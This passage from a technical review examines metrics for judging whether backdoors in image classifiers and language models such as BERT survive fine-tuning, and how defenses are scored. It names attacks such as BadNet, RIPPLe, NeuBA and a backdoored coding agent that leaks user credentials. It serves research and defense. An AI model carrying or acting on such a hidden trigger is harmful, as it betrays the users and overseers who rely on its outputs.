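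### Loss of accuracy on triggered inputs

A researcher can also ignore the target and measure whether the trigger makes the model wrong more often. Gu and colleagues traced a backdoor from a U.S. traffic-sign network with three classes to a Swedish one with five. The backdoor had no single target even in the U.S. network, which they had trained to give a random wrong label whenever a sign carried the trigger. This training cut the U.S. network's accuracy on triggered signs to 1.3%. Accuracy was therefore a natural measure of the backdoor before and after the transfer.

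Their overall result, a loss of about 11 points beyond what the trigger caused in a clean network, conceals large differences between the Swedish classes. The losses here are in percentage points of accuracy:

| Swedish class | Loss without backdoor | Loss with backdoor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | −2.4 | 11.6 | 14.0 |
| Mandatory | 4.8 | 22.3 | 17.5 |
| Prohibitory | 4.3 | 8.3 | 4.0 |
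| Warning | 17.3 | 22.6 | 5.3 |
| Other | 2.4 | 17.2 | 14.8 |

The backdoored network lost the most accuracy on warning signs, but the clean network lost nearly as much, so the backdoor accounts for only about five points of the loss. Without the clean network for comparison, the backdoor would have seemed most effective on warning signs. The table gives no error ranges, so small differences between classes may be due to chance.

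Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, also measured accuracy. They hid the backdoor in the network's architecture, the arrangement of its layers and connections, instead of in its weights. The attacker can't know what weights the victim will end up with, so their version of the attack can't aim at a particular class. They reported accuracy without the trigger, accuracy with it, and the ratio of the two:

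$$\text{accuracy ratio} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the trigger}}{\text{accuracy with the trigger}}$$

On CIFAR-10, before any fine-tuning, a model with no backdoor had accuracies of 81.4% and 77.8%, a ratio of 1.05. The model with the architectural backdoor had accuracies of 80.2% and 10.0%, a ratio of about 8.

To test survival, Bober-Irizar and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers of German traffic signs on a much smaller set of Belgian ones, using ten classes that match across the two countries. The architectural backdoor kept its effect. A backdoor from poisoned data faded slowly, and one that the attacker wrote directly into the weights disappeared after a single epoch. Because the classes match, the researchers could have measured ASR in the usual way for a targeted attack, but this attack had no target label.

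Low accuracy doesn't show which labels the model predicts. When Bober-Irizar and colleagues retrained the backdoored architecture from scratch on photographs of 12 celebrities, the model labeled every photograph with the trigger "Will Smith". That label is correct only for photographs of Will Smith, so the trigger cut accuracy to the level of random guessing.

This also explains why the triggered accuracy on Belgian signs sometimes moved during fine-tuning. The backdoor made the model give the same answer for every triggered image, and that answer occasionally changed. If the answer switches from a sign that makes up 20% of the test images to one that makes up 5%, accuracy drops from 20% to 5%, although the trigger still controls every output.

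The number of classes affects the accuracy ratio too. With two equally common classes, a trigger that sends every input to one class still leaves 50% accuracy, so the ratio can't exceed 2. A ratio of 1.9 would therefore mean nearly complete control with two classes but a much weaker effect with ten.

### The share that falls into one class

If the concern is that the trigger forces some fixed answer, the researcher can compute the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to each class and take the largest:

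$$\text{concentration} = \max_j \frac{\text{number of triggered inputs assigned to class } j}{\text{number of triggered inputs}}$$

Sha and colleagues looked for this kind of effect in classifiers backdoored on CIFAR-100 and then fine-tuned on either CIFAR-10 or GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. They expected a surviving trigger to send images to "the same (but random) class". For a backdoor with a simple visible patch, the success rate on CIFAR-10 was 37.8% after one epoch and about 20% after 20 epochs.

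If a fine-tuned model puts 20% of triggered images into one class, how strongly that suggests a surviving backdoor depends on how the researcher picked the class. If the researcher fixed the class in advance and a clean model puts 2% of triggered images from other classes into it, 20% is a clear effect. If the researcher picked the largest class after seeing the outputs, 20% is weaker evidence, because an accurate model with no backdoor already scores about 10% on ten equally common classes. In both cases, the 20% is not directly comparable with the backdoor's original attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-100, which counts images sent to a class that is missing from the new task.

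An invented example shows how far the two approaches can diverge. A researcher fine-tunes the same implant ten times for a task with ten classes, each time with a fresh classifier. In every run, the trigger sends all the test images to a single class, but to a different class each time:

| Measure | Value in each run | Average over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| ASR for "airplane" | 100% in one run, 0% in the other nine | 10% |
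| Concentration | 100% in every run | 100% |

The average ASR is 10% whichever class the researcher fixes as the target, the same as a model that guesses at random would score. A reader who sees only this average would probably conclude that fine-tuning had removed the backdoor, although the trigger controlled every output in every run. The researcher also has to compute concentration within each run before averaging, because pooling the outputs of all ten runs would put a tenth of them in each class and lower the concentration to 10%.

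Both averages are correct, but they measure success for different attackers. An attacker who needs the trigger to produce "airplane" succeeds in one run out of ten. An attacker who only wants the model to fail, or who can query the finished model to find out which label the trigger produces, succeeds in every run.

### Choosing the class without inflating the score

Picking the largest class after the fact inflates the trigger's measured effect, because chance alone makes some classes larger than others. Suppose the trigger makes a ten-class model guess uniformly at random. Each class's expected share of the outputs is 10%, but the largest share will average about 15% with 100 test images and about 11.5% with 1,000. With two classes, the largest share can never be below 50%, even if the trigger does nothing.

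The cure is to choose the class on one set of inputs and compute the score on another:

1. Split the triggered test inputs at random into two halves.
2. On the first half, find the class that the model gives most often.
3. On the second half, leave out inputs that really belong to that class and compute the share of the rest that the model assigns to it.
4. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the two scores.

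This gives 10% on average for the model that guesses at random, because luck in the first half doesn't carry over to the second. It still gives 100% in every run of the invented example with ten runs. If the two halves give different classes, that alone suggests that the trigger doesn't strongly favour any one class.

Splitting the images into halves removes only the effect of chance. A clean model may consistently mistake images with a white square for airplanes, and "airplane" would then be the most common prediction in both halves. To get a baseline, the researcher therefore has to put a never-backdoored model through the same steps, including selecting the class that this model predicts most often for images with the trigger.

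Zhang, Xiao and colleagues chose the label another way. Their attack, NeuBA, ties each of six triggers to a fixed list of output features during the attacker's training, without knowledge of the victim's labels. After the victim's fine-tuning, they gave the model an input containing only the trigger, took the class it predicted as that trigger's target, and computed an ordinary ASR for that class. This choice of label doesn't use the test inputs, so it avoids the inflation that comes from picking the largest class.

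Their final figures still involve some selection, because they had six triggers for two classes and reported the best ASR for each class. For BERT on movie reviews, the results were 100% for "positive" and 93.0% for "negative", averaged over five runs that varied considerably. Picking the best of six triggers can't make an ineffective backdoor score that high, but it could affect a comparison between two attacks that both score around 95%. Choosing the best trigger on separate inputs would avoid the problem.

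Sometimes no trigger leads to a given class. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues tested one of their image networks on a task that sorts waste into organic and recyclable, and all the triggers led to "organic". They reported an ASR of 100% for "organic" and a dash for "recyclable". A dash is better than 0%, because 0% could also mean that a trigger for "recyclable" existed but didn't work.

NeuBA's creators tested it only on two-class tasks, including a traffic-sign task that they had cut down to two signs. They argued that adding classes would not affect the link between a trigger and its label. Wang and colleagues later adapted NeuBA to tasks with more classes and counted an attack as successful when the model predicted the attacker's intended class. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 82.0% with one type of network but only 13.7% with ResNet-18.

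The trigger may have sent images to a different class, so the 13.7% doesn't necessarily mean that fine-tuning erased the backdoor. This is plausible because, in a plot by Wang and colleagues, none of NeuBA's fixed feature lists fell among the features of dog images in ResNet-18. NeuBA can therefore reliably force some label without forcing the one the attacker wants. To find out which happened with ResNet-18, one would need the share of triggered images that the model assigned to each class.

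### The distance between output distributions

Zhang, Shen and colleagues compared all the classes at once. They recorded the share of outputs in each class with the trigger, P(j), and without it, Q(j), and computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions:

$$D_{KL} = \sum_j P(j)\,\ln\frac{P(j)}{Q(j)}$$

The divergence is zero if the trigger leaves the shares unchanged and grows as they move apart. In the text experiments, the victim froze the backdoored language model and trained only a new classifier on a task unrelated to the attacker's. The results include these, with an image task for comparison:

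| New task | Number of classes | Class that gained most | Share without trigger | Share with trigger | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 2 | Positive | about 52% | 100% | 0.66 |
| DBPedia, original target "positive" | 14 | Album | 19.2% | 80.8% | 0.96 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 10 | Class 9 | 4.2% | 42.9% | 1.05 |
| DBPedia, original target "Business" | 14 | Company | 10.8% | 100% | 2.22 |
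| DBPedia, original target "negative" | 14 | Animal | 6.1% | 99.9% | 2.79 |

The 52% can be calculated from the divergence. When every triggered input goes to one class, the formula reduces to ln(1/Q), where Q is the share of inputs that class received without the trigger. "Company" and "Animal" both received nearly all the triggered texts, but "Animal" has the higher divergence because it was rarer without the trigger. On film reviews, sending every triggered input to one class gives a divergence of only 0.66, less than the 1.05 for house numbers, where the trigger sent under half of the images to one class. KL divergences from different tasks therefore can't be used to rank how well backdoors survived unless the researcher also reports the shares.

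Zhang, Shen and colleagues replaced the first word of every text with the trigger word, which could also shift the outputs without any backdoor. But with "Trump" as the trigger in both cases, the model classified most of the DBPedia texts as "Album" when the attacker's original target was "positive" and as "Animal" when it was "negative". The word's ordinary effect can't easily explain both results. Interpreting small differences would still require a model that was never backdoored for comparison.

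A more serious weakness is that the KL divergence ignores which inputs end up in which class. Gu and colleagues trained one network to label each triggered handwritten digit as the next digit up, and it did so for more than 99% of triggered images. If all the digits are equally common, this leaves the shares almost unchanged, and the divergence is close to zero even though nearly every answer is wrong. For a perfectly accurate model with ten equally common classes and a very large test set, four possible triggers would score as follows:

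| What the trigger does | Accuracy with trigger | Concentration | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 10% | 0 |
| Sends every image to one class | 10% | 100% | 2.30 |
| Makes the model guess at random | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Moves every image to the next class | 0% | 10% | 0 |

Accuracy and concentration together distinguish all four cases, while the KL divergence detects only one of the three harmful triggers. Researchers could avoid choosing among these measures by publishing a full table of correct labels against model outputs, with and without the trigger, from which readers could compute any of them.

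A small divergence on an unrelated task doesn't show that the backdoor is gone either. Zhang, Shen and colleagues also made implants whose triggers had little effect on unrelated tasks, with most divergences below 0.1 for the sentiment backdoor. When they trained new sentiment classifiers on these implants, which have the attacker's target label, the ASR was still between 61.5% and 96.1%.

### Whether the trigger still moves the features

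All the measures so far depend on the new classifier's outputs, but a researcher can also examine the features it receives. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the U.S. network's last convolutional layer that responded only when the trigger was present. After the transfer, the same neurons responded to Swedish signs with the trigger.

That result is weaker evidence of survival than it may seem, because the victim retrained only the later layers and left the weights that detect the trigger unchanged. The test does show that the detector works on signs from another country, but fine-tuning could not have erased it. The same applies to a plot by Zhang, Shen and colleagues in which triggered and clean texts form separate clusters, because their victim also froze the backdoored model.

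When the target label is missing, a researcher can still test whether the trigger affects the model's features. The researcher runs each input with and without the trigger, measures how far the features move, and does the same on a never-backdoored model that went through the same fine-tuning. The comparison is necessary because any visible sticker or inserted word will move the features somewhat. The test is more informative after fine-tuning that updates all the weights than after fine-tuning that updates only some of them.

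Such a test can detect a reaction to the trigger even when the model's answer doesn't change. Suppose an image scores 5 for "dog" and 3 for "cat", and the trigger raises the "cat" score by 1. The model still answers "dog", so accuracy, concentration and the KL divergence all stay the same, but the features have changed. A shift in the features therefore doesn't prove that the attacker can still change the model's answers.

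## Reading attack success together with clean accuracy

Even when the new task includes the attacker's target, the attack success rate (ASR) can be low because fine-tuning has broken the model. If an image classifier answers "dog" for every picture and the attacker's target is "airplane", the ASR is 0%, but the model is useless. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) reports a similar failure with ABL, a defense that tries to make a model unlearn suspicious training examples. When applied to 50 image classifiers without a working backdoor, ABL ruined 41 of them.

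### A high ASR in a useless filter

The spam results from Kurita and colleagues show the reverse error. In one setting the attacker had the victim's Enron emails, and in the other only a similar dataset, Lingspam.

| Implant | Attacker's data | ASR | Macro F1 on clean emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean BERT) | – | 0.4% | 99.0 |
| BadNet | Enron | 97.1% | 41.0 |
| RIPPLe | Enron | 0.4% | 98.8 |
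| RIPPLES | Enron | 57.8% | 98.8 |
| BadNet | Lingspam | 97.3% | 41.0 |
| RIPPLe | Lingspam | 24.5% | 68.1 |
| RIPPLES | Lingspam | 60.5% | 68.8 |

Macro F1 is an alternative to accuracy that gives both classes equal weight by averaging their F1 scores. The F1 score for a class combines the share of that class's messages that the filter finds with the share of messages the filter assigns to the class that belong there.

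BadNet has the highest ASR in the table, but its backdoor does not survive in practice, because no company would install a filter that scores 41.0 when an ordinary BERT scores 99.0 after the same training. Only RIPPLES with the Enron data combines a substantial ASR with normal performance. The backdoor was really removed from RIPPLe with the same data, where the ASR equals the floor and there is almost no loss of performance.

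BadNet's score of 41.0 is also about what a filter would get by labelling every message "not spam" if 70% of the test messages were legitimate. The false triggering rate would show whether the filter did this.

Kurita and colleagues tuned the attacks on IMDb film reviews, where they allowed a performance loss of at most two points. They used the same settings for spam, where BadNet lost 58 points. Researchers therefore have to check that a limit on lost accuracy holds on each dataset for which they report results.

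Poor accuracy can also make a weak backdoor look stronger. When the attacker had only IMDb reviews, the BadNet implant for the sentiment task had an ASR of 14.5%, about ten points above the floor. But the model's clean accuracy was 83.1%, so it misclassified about 17% of ordinary reviews, and mistakes at that rate could account for the whole 14.5%.

### Which accuracy to compare with

The right reference for clean accuracy is a clean pretrained model fine-tuned with the same recipe, because it shows the accuracy the victim could have expected without a backdoor. Kurita and colleagues use this comparison to define the attacker's goal. The backdoored model should perform as well as a clean one after fine-tuning, or the victim may become suspicious. The reference needs no extra training, because the researcher already uses the same clean model to measure the floor for attack success.

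Studies of defenses usually compare the cleaned model with the backdoored model before cleaning. A victim with a new task can't make that comparison, because the backdoored model doesn't have a classifier for that task yet. Even when the task stays the same, the result depends on how well the attacker trained the backdoored model.

Xu and colleagues measured the difference with BadNets implants on CIFAR-10. They fine-tuned each implant and a "twin", a model from the same training run with practically no poison. Their averages over eleven runs give these accuracies:

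| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 91.65% | 90.64% | 1.01 |
| Twin | 93.71% | 93.58% | 0.13 |

The backdoored model lost one point of clean accuracy from its own starting point. After fine-tuning, it was 2.94 points worse than its clean twin, but it had already been 2.06 points behind before fine-tuning began. A victim who knows how well clean models do on the task would notice the 2.94-point gap.

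A defense can even seem to improve a model if the model was under-trained to begin with. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark with 11,492 pairings of attacks and defenses on image classifiers. Xu and colleagues found that the settings for three of its sixteen attacks first lower the learning rate at epoch 100, when training ends, so the rate never falls and the models are under-trained. On twins trained with one of these schedules, three defenses based on fine-tuning or pruning raised accuracy by an average of 1.84 points. When Xu and colleagues corrected only the schedule, the same defenses lowered accuracy by 0.78 points.

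This affected published claims. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) reports an average accuracy of 91.70% after its defense, compared with 91.34% for the undefended models. According to Xu and colleagues, excluding the two under-trained models from the average turns this gain into a loss. Testing the defense on a model with no backdoor would have revealed the problem. But in *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and found that too few report how a defense behaves when there is no attack.

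### Robust accuracy

When fine-tuning lowers the ASR, triggered inputs may go back to their correct labels or move to other wrong ones. Robust accuracy separates the two outcomes:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of triggered non-target inputs that the model labels correctly}}{\text{number of triggered non-target inputs}}$$

Every triggered input from outside the target class gets the target label, its true label or some other wrong label, so

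$$\text{ASR} + \text{robust accuracy} + \text{share of other errors} = 1$$

Suppose two image classifiers both have an ASR of 5% after fine-tuning. The first has a robust accuracy of 90% and gives the remaining 5% of triggered images some other wrong label, so it has largely recovered. The second has a robust accuracy of 30%, so it gives 65% of triggered images a wrong label that the attacker didn't choose. If its clean accuracy is still 90%, the trigger still disrupts the model, even though it rarely produces the attacker's label. In a two-class task such as spam filtering, there is no other wrong label, so robust accuracy is 100% minus the ASR and adds no information.

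Wu and colleagues found that the share of other errors after a defense rose with the number of classes, from CIFAR-10 (10 classes) through GTSRB (43) and CIFAR-100 (100) to Tiny ImageNet (200). They suggest that correct labels are harder to recover when there are more classes.

Part of the pattern probably has a simpler cause, ordinary classification error. A normally trained network of the type they used misclassifies 6% of clean CIFAR-10 images, but 29% on CIFAR-100 and 42% on Tiny ImageNet, so many triggered images would get a wrong label even without a backdoor. Ordinary error can't explain why GTSRB came out worse than CIFAR-10, because the same type of network misclassifies only 2% of clean GTSRB images. To separate the two causes, researchers can measure the robust accuracy of a normally trained network after the same fine-tuning.

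### The defense effectiveness rating

Many papers combine ASR and clean accuracy in one score. Zhu, Wei and colleagues, in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, introduced the most common one, the defense effectiveness rating (DER):

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta\text{ASR}) - \max(0, \Delta\text{ACC}) + 1}{2}$$

ΔASR is the drop in ASR and ΔACC the drop in clean accuracy, both measured relative to the backdoored model and written as fractions. A defense that brings the ASR from 100% to zero without lowering clean accuracy scores 1, and one that changes nothing scores 0.5. Copying the formula from its original source is safest, because *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) prints it with the two drops swapped and a bracket in the wrong place, so that a perfect defense would score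 −1. This is presumably a misprint, since the paper gives the range as 0 to 1.

Two quite different results can have the same DER:

| Result | Calculation | DER |
|---|---|---|
| ASR falls from 100% to 10%, accuracy falls by 10 points | (0.9 − 0.1 + 1) / 2 | 0.90 |
| ASR falls from 100% to 20%, accuracy stays the same | (0.8 − 0 + 1) / 2 | 0.90 |

A service that expects frequent attacks might prefer the model with the lower ASR. The ten-point loss in clean accuracy would matter more to a service that is rarely attacked, because the loss affects every ordinary user.

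Zhu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results contain a tie of this kind. Both defenses below were tested against the same attack. Before either defense, the backdoored model had a clean accuracy of 93.01% and an ASR of 99.06%. Fine-pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean images, then fine-tunes the network.

| Defense | Clean accuracy after | ASR after | DER |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | 71.68% | 0.86% | 88.44% |
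| Fine-pruning | 92.05% | 21.32% | 88.39% |

ABL nearly eliminated the attack but lowered accuracy by 21 points. Fine-pruning lowered accuracy by one point, but the attack still worked on a fifth of triggered images. The DER gives the two defenses equal scores because it gives a point of accuracy the same weight as a point of ASR, a weighting few users would choose deliberately.

The rating also measures how much the ASR drops rather than how much risk remains. Another attack in the same experiments started with an ASR of only 74.42%. Zhu and colleagues' proposed defense reduced it to 1.03% with almost no loss of accuracy and scored 86.69%. Fine-pruning scored higher in the table, even though it left an ASR of 21.32%.

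A ruined model can also get a higher DER than an untouched one. If a ten-class model falls from 90% accuracy to 10% because it gives every input the same non-target label, its ASR falls from 100% to zero and its DER is (1 − 0.8 + 1) / 2 = 0.60, compared with 0.50 for the untouched model.

Finally, the DER formula treats any increase in accuracy or ASR as no change. Zhu and colleagues justify this by saying that increases are rare, but under-trained models often gain accuracy from fine-tuning, and the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted during pretraining became far more effective with further training.

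### Comparing methods at equal accuracy

Plotting ASR against clean accuracy at several values of one setting, such as the learning rate or the number of pruned neurons, gives a curve for each method, which is more informative than a single point. *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) varied a pruning threshold. At a threshold of 7, ASR fell from 81.61% to 48.42% and accuracy dropped by 1.7%. At 6, ASR fell to 42.99%, but accuracy dropped more.

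Plotting ASR against clean accuracy across each method's settings makes it possible to compare methods at equal accuracy. Suppose method A reaches an ASR of 5% with 88% accuracy, and method B reaches 15% with 92%, so neither is clearly better. If a gentler setting of A gives 92% accuracy and an ASR of 30%, B is better for anyone who needs that accuracy. A study of survival can use the same plot, with one curve for each implant and the victim's learning rate varying along the curve.

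Researchers can also set a limit on clean accuracy loss in advance and report the lowest ASR within it. Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, stopped any defense that lowered clean accuracy by more than 2%. Within that limit, fine-tuning reduced the ASR of their weakest implant from 80.1% to 70.3% and that of their strongest from 95.7% to 95.5%. They found that a looser limit let defenses reduce the ASR further, except for methods that lowered accuracy only slightly. Their conclusion that the backdoor resists defenses therefore holds for the 2% limit.

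It also depends on the amount of clean data. The defenses had 1% of the training set, but with about 40% of it, or 512,466 images, fine-tuning could remove the weakest backdoor completely without exceeding the limit on accuracy loss. That limit also needs a clear unit. The clean model's accuracy was 68.49%, so "2%" could mean two percentage points or a relative loss of 2%, which is about 1.4 points.

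The choice of setting must not depend on information the defender lacks. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) selects the operating point with the highest DER, but calculating the DER requires the ASR, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure. Xu and colleagues show how much this can matter for ANP, a pruning defense. When ANP's threshold was chosen using the ASR on test data, as the benchmark does, ANP lowered the BadNets twins' accuracy by 2.49 points. With a rule that never used the ASR, it lowered their accuracy by 6.44 points.

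### Who sets the budget

A victim who is only adapting a model to a new task will accept almost no loss of accuracy. Kurita and colleagues' harsher fine-tuning recipe lowered even the clean sentiment model's accuracy by two points, so a victim who tried both recipes on held-out reviews would choose the gentler one.

Someone who suspects a backdoor may gladly give up two points of clean accuracy to weaken it, and might consider the very high learning rates that Sha and colleagues tested. *Pick your Poison* (2023), by Lukas and Kerschbaum, describes repair methods that lose less than 2% of test accuracy. That loss might be too much for a medical classifier but would hardly matter for one that sorts a photo album.

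A cautious user may also clean a model that has no backdoor. If a share p of downloaded models has one, Xu and colleagues give the expected loss of accuracy as

$$\text{expected loss} = (1-p)\,c_{\text{clean}} + p\,c_{\text{backdoored}}$$

where the two costs are the points lost on a clean and on a backdoored model. An unlearning defense called SAU cost 1.39 points on backdoored models but 2.70 on the twins. If one download in a hundred has a backdoor, the expected loss is 0.99 × 2.70 + 0.01 × 1.39 ≈ 2.69 points, nearly twice the published cost.

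### Several capability tests for language models

A single accuracy figure describes a spam filter fairly well, but not a language model that people use to answer questions, write code and follow detailed instructions. Fine-tuning can improve one of these abilities while damaging another. If a model loses 20 points on a coding test and gains 10 on each of two other tests, its average stays the same even though it has become much worse at coding. Researchers should report the score on each test separately and decide before fine-tuning how large a drop they will accept on each.

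At least one test should cover the skill that the attack requires. Zhan and colleagues' backdoored coding agent had to use its tools to send the user's credentials to the attacker. If fine-tuning makes such an agent worse at using tools, the ASR can fall even though the model still responds to the trigger. The damage might not show up on a test of general knowledge, but it would on ordinary tool-using tasks. The attack could work again once somebody trains the agent to use tools properly.

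Each test also needs results from a clean model given the same training. Xu and colleagues cite a language-model study by Bouger and colleagues (2026) that attributes the loss of capability it reports to the continued pretraining itself. Without the clean model, a reader could easily mistake such a loss for an effect of removing the backdoor.

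## The victim's fine-tuning settings

A victim can turn a backdoor that works every time into one that barely works by changing only the learning rate. The best-documented case is BERT fine-tuned on SST-2, the film-review dataset that Kurita and colleagues used for their sentiment task. They fine-tuned their backdoored models with two recipes, and Li and colleagues later tested two of the same attacks at a higher learning rate. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after fine-tuning, for an attacker who had the victim's training data.

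| Source | Learning rate | Batch size | Floor | BadNet | RIPPLe | RIPPLES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurita and colleagues | 2e-5 | 32 | 4.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Kurita and colleagues | 5e-5 | 8 | 6.3% | 39.5% | 50.5% | 63.1% |
| Li and colleagues | 1e-4 | 32 | 8.9% | 12.0% | 18.0% | – |

BadNet survives fine-tuning with the first recipe but not with the last, so a researcher who tried only one of them would reach a different conclusion about its durability depending on which they chose.

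The drop is even steeper when the attacker has similar data instead of the victim's own. RIPPLe implants trained on Amazon reviews kept an ASR of 100% under the gentler recipe, but fell to 10.3%, four points above the floor, at a learning rate of 5e-5 and a batch size of 8. The ranking of the attacks also changes. With Yelp reviews, BadNet and RIPPLe tied at 100% under the gentler recipe. Under the harsher one, BadNet kept 25.5%, while RIPPLe, which was designed to survive fine-tuning, kept only 14.3%.

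The last row of the table comes from a different laboratory, which changed more than the learning rate. Li and colleagues made "negative" the target instead of "positive", drew their triggers from a slightly different list of letter strings, and trained every implant for five epochs, whereas Kurita and colleagues set a fixed number of training steps for each attack. Li and colleagues also left out RIPPLES because they thought its changes to word embeddings made a fair comparison impossible. So we can't attribute the whole fall from 39.5% to 12.0% to the learning rate.

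Li and colleagues also varied the learning rate within their own set-up, which is better evidence. All the attacks worked at 2e-5. They began to fade at 5e-5, and by 7e-5 both BadNet and RIPPLe were below 50%. The paper gives 2e-5 to 5e-5 as the normal range for BERT, so the decline starts at the top of that range and mostly happens above it. The paper's main sentiment results use 1e-4, twice the top of the range.

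A learning-rate range that is normal for one model and task may not work for another. Kurita and colleagues abandoned learning rates above 2e-5 for spam because training on clean data diverged. But Li and colleagues trained a clean BERT on the same Enron emails at 5e-5 and got an F1 score of 99.0. Small differences in set-up apparently determine which learning rates are usable.

### Which setting does the damage

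Kurita and colleagues' harsher recipe changes the learning rate and the batch size together. They also changed one setting at a time, for RIPPLES on SST-2:

| Change from the default recipe | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92.3% |
| Learning rate of 5e-5 | 65.0% | 90.1% |
| Batch size of 8 | 99.7% | 91.4% |
| Weight decay of 1e-5 | 100% | 91.3% |
| SGD instead of Adam | 100% | 91.4% |

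The higher learning rate causes nearly all of the drop in attack success rate (ASR). With both changes, the ASR was 63.1%, about two points lower than with the higher learning rate alone.

The batch-size result suggests that the damage does not depend on the total amount of training, roughly the learning rate times the number of steps. Cutting the batch from 32 to 8 quadruples the number of steps in an epoch, while the higher learning rate makes each step only 2.5 times as large, yet the higher learning rate did far more harm. Kurita and colleagues also checked whether the harm came from a mismatch between the attacker's learning rate and the victim's. When they trained the implant at 5e-5 as well, the ASR after fine-tuning was 60.2%, no better than before.

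The result for SGD (stochastic gradient descent) looks like good evidence that the choice of optimizer doesn't matter, but it may only show that SGD hardly changed the model. The two optimizers use the learning rate η differently:

$$\text{SGD: } \Delta w = -\eta\, g \qquad\qquad \text{Adam: } \Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

Here g is the gradient for one weight, m is a running average of recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Because Adam divides by the typical size of the gradient, a weight can move by about η per step even if its gradient is very small, whereas with SGD the step would also be small.

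A rough calculation illustrates the difference. The base version of BERT has about 110 million weights. If Adam's first step moves most of them by 2e-5 each, the model moves a distance of about 2e-5 × √110,000,000 ≈ 0.2. An SGD step moves the model by 2e-5 times the length of the gradient. If that length is 1, three epochs on SST-2, or about 6,300 steps, move the model by 0.13 if every step points the same way, and by less otherwise. The entire SGD run would then move the model less than Adam's first step does. The true gradient length is unknown, but a length of 10 would raise the limit only to 1.3, or about six Adam steps of that size.

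Kurita and colleagues list no separate learning rate for SGD, so they presumably kept 2e-5. The clean accuracy of 91.4% doesn't prove that SGD trained the model properly, because the attacker had already trained this implant on SST-2. A fair test of the backdoor would use a learning rate already shown to work when training an ordinary BERT on the task with SGD.

The weight-decay result has the same problem. Weight decay pulls every weight slightly toward zero at each step. The common version shrinks each weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay coefficient. With a coefficient of 1e-5, the weights would shrink by about a millionth over the whole run, which is too little to show whether weight decay affects backdoors.

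### Large learning rates in image classifiers

Sha and colleagues explored a much wider range of learning rates on image classifiers, in three scenarios. In the encoder scenario, the user downloads a network that turns images into features and builds a classifier on top. In the transfer scenario, the user downloads a classifier, replaces its last layer and trains it for a new task. In the standalone scenario, the user fine-tunes the model only to clean it, with no new task.

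"Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks" compares conventional fine-tuning of all the weights with a new method, "super-fine-tuning". Super-fine-tuning repeatedly raises the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.1 and lowers it again, then continues the cycles with a peak of 0.001. The high rates are meant to erase the backdoor and the low ones to preserve accuracy.

| Scenario | Attack and data | Fine-tuning | ASR before | ASR after |
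|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | BadEncoder, CIFAR-10 to STL-10 | Conventional, 1 epoch | 99.8% | 12.7% |
| Transfer | BadNets, CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | Conventional, 100 epochs | 94.5% | 22.1% |
| Transfer | BadNets, CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | Super-fine-tuning, 3 epochs | 94.5% | 9.6% |
| Standalone | Blended, CIFAR-10 | Conventional, 100 epochs | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| Standalone | Blended, CIFAR-10 | Super-fine-tuning | 99.8% | 8.1% |

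In the encoder scenario, the backdoor's survival depends partly on which weights the user trains. The 99.8% is the ASR when the user freezes the encoder and trains only the classifier, as earlier work on such attacks had assumed users would. A single epoch of training all the weights cut it to 12.7%. Since STL-10 has ten classes, much of the 12.7% may be ordinary mistakes, or correct answers if the count included images of the target class. The backdoor can also fail when the encoder is frozen, as it did with an encoder trained on STL-10 and a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, where the ASR was 0.2%.

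The transfer figures need more caution, because the attacker's original label is missing from the new task.

The learning rate can strongly affect whether a backdoor survives, as results for the Blended attack show. This attack mixes a faint pattern into the whole picture. After 100 epochs of conventional fine-tuning, the model still gave the target on 97.8% of triggered images. When Sha and colleagues varied the learning rate in the standalone scenario, the backdoor survived 100 epochs at a small rate, faded gradually at 0.001 and disappeared within one epoch at 0.1.

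It is unclear which learning rate produced the 97.8%. According to the paper, conventional fine-tuning uses the rate from the original training, which the section on training details lists as 0.001. But the comparison of learning rates treats 0.001 as an increase from 0.0001 and describes the original rate as the small one at which the backdoor survives. The same comparison shows that a tenfold difference in learning rate can determine whether the backdoor survives.

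Sha and colleagues report that higher constant learning rates lower clean accuracy, so their method, super-fine-tuning, alternates high and low rates. It worked well with the full dataset, keeping the Blended model's clean accuracy at 93.7%, but few users of a downloaded model have a clean copy of all the original training images. With 20% of the images, the method still reduced the ASR to 4.4%, but with 10% the ASR stayed at 95.4%. Raising the peak rate from 0.1 to 0.3 made removal possible with 10% of the data but lowered clean accuracy from 91.9% to 88.1%.

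Sha and colleagues also tested how quickly an attacker could restore the backdoor. Fine-tuning had reduced the ASR of a BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10 from 95.4% to 7.3%. They then trained the cleaned model on data with 10% of the images poisoned, and the ASR reached 93.5% within two epochs. A model that had never had the backdoor took seven epochs to reach a similar level.

The difference suggests that cleaning leaves some trace of the backdoor. But the attacker had to supply triggered images again, so the experiment doesn't show that the backdoor would return without them. The difference also depended on the cleaning method. With 0.1% of the images poisoned, a model cleaned by super-fine-tuning reached 2.3% after three epochs, compared with 76.3% for one cleaned by the defense ABL.

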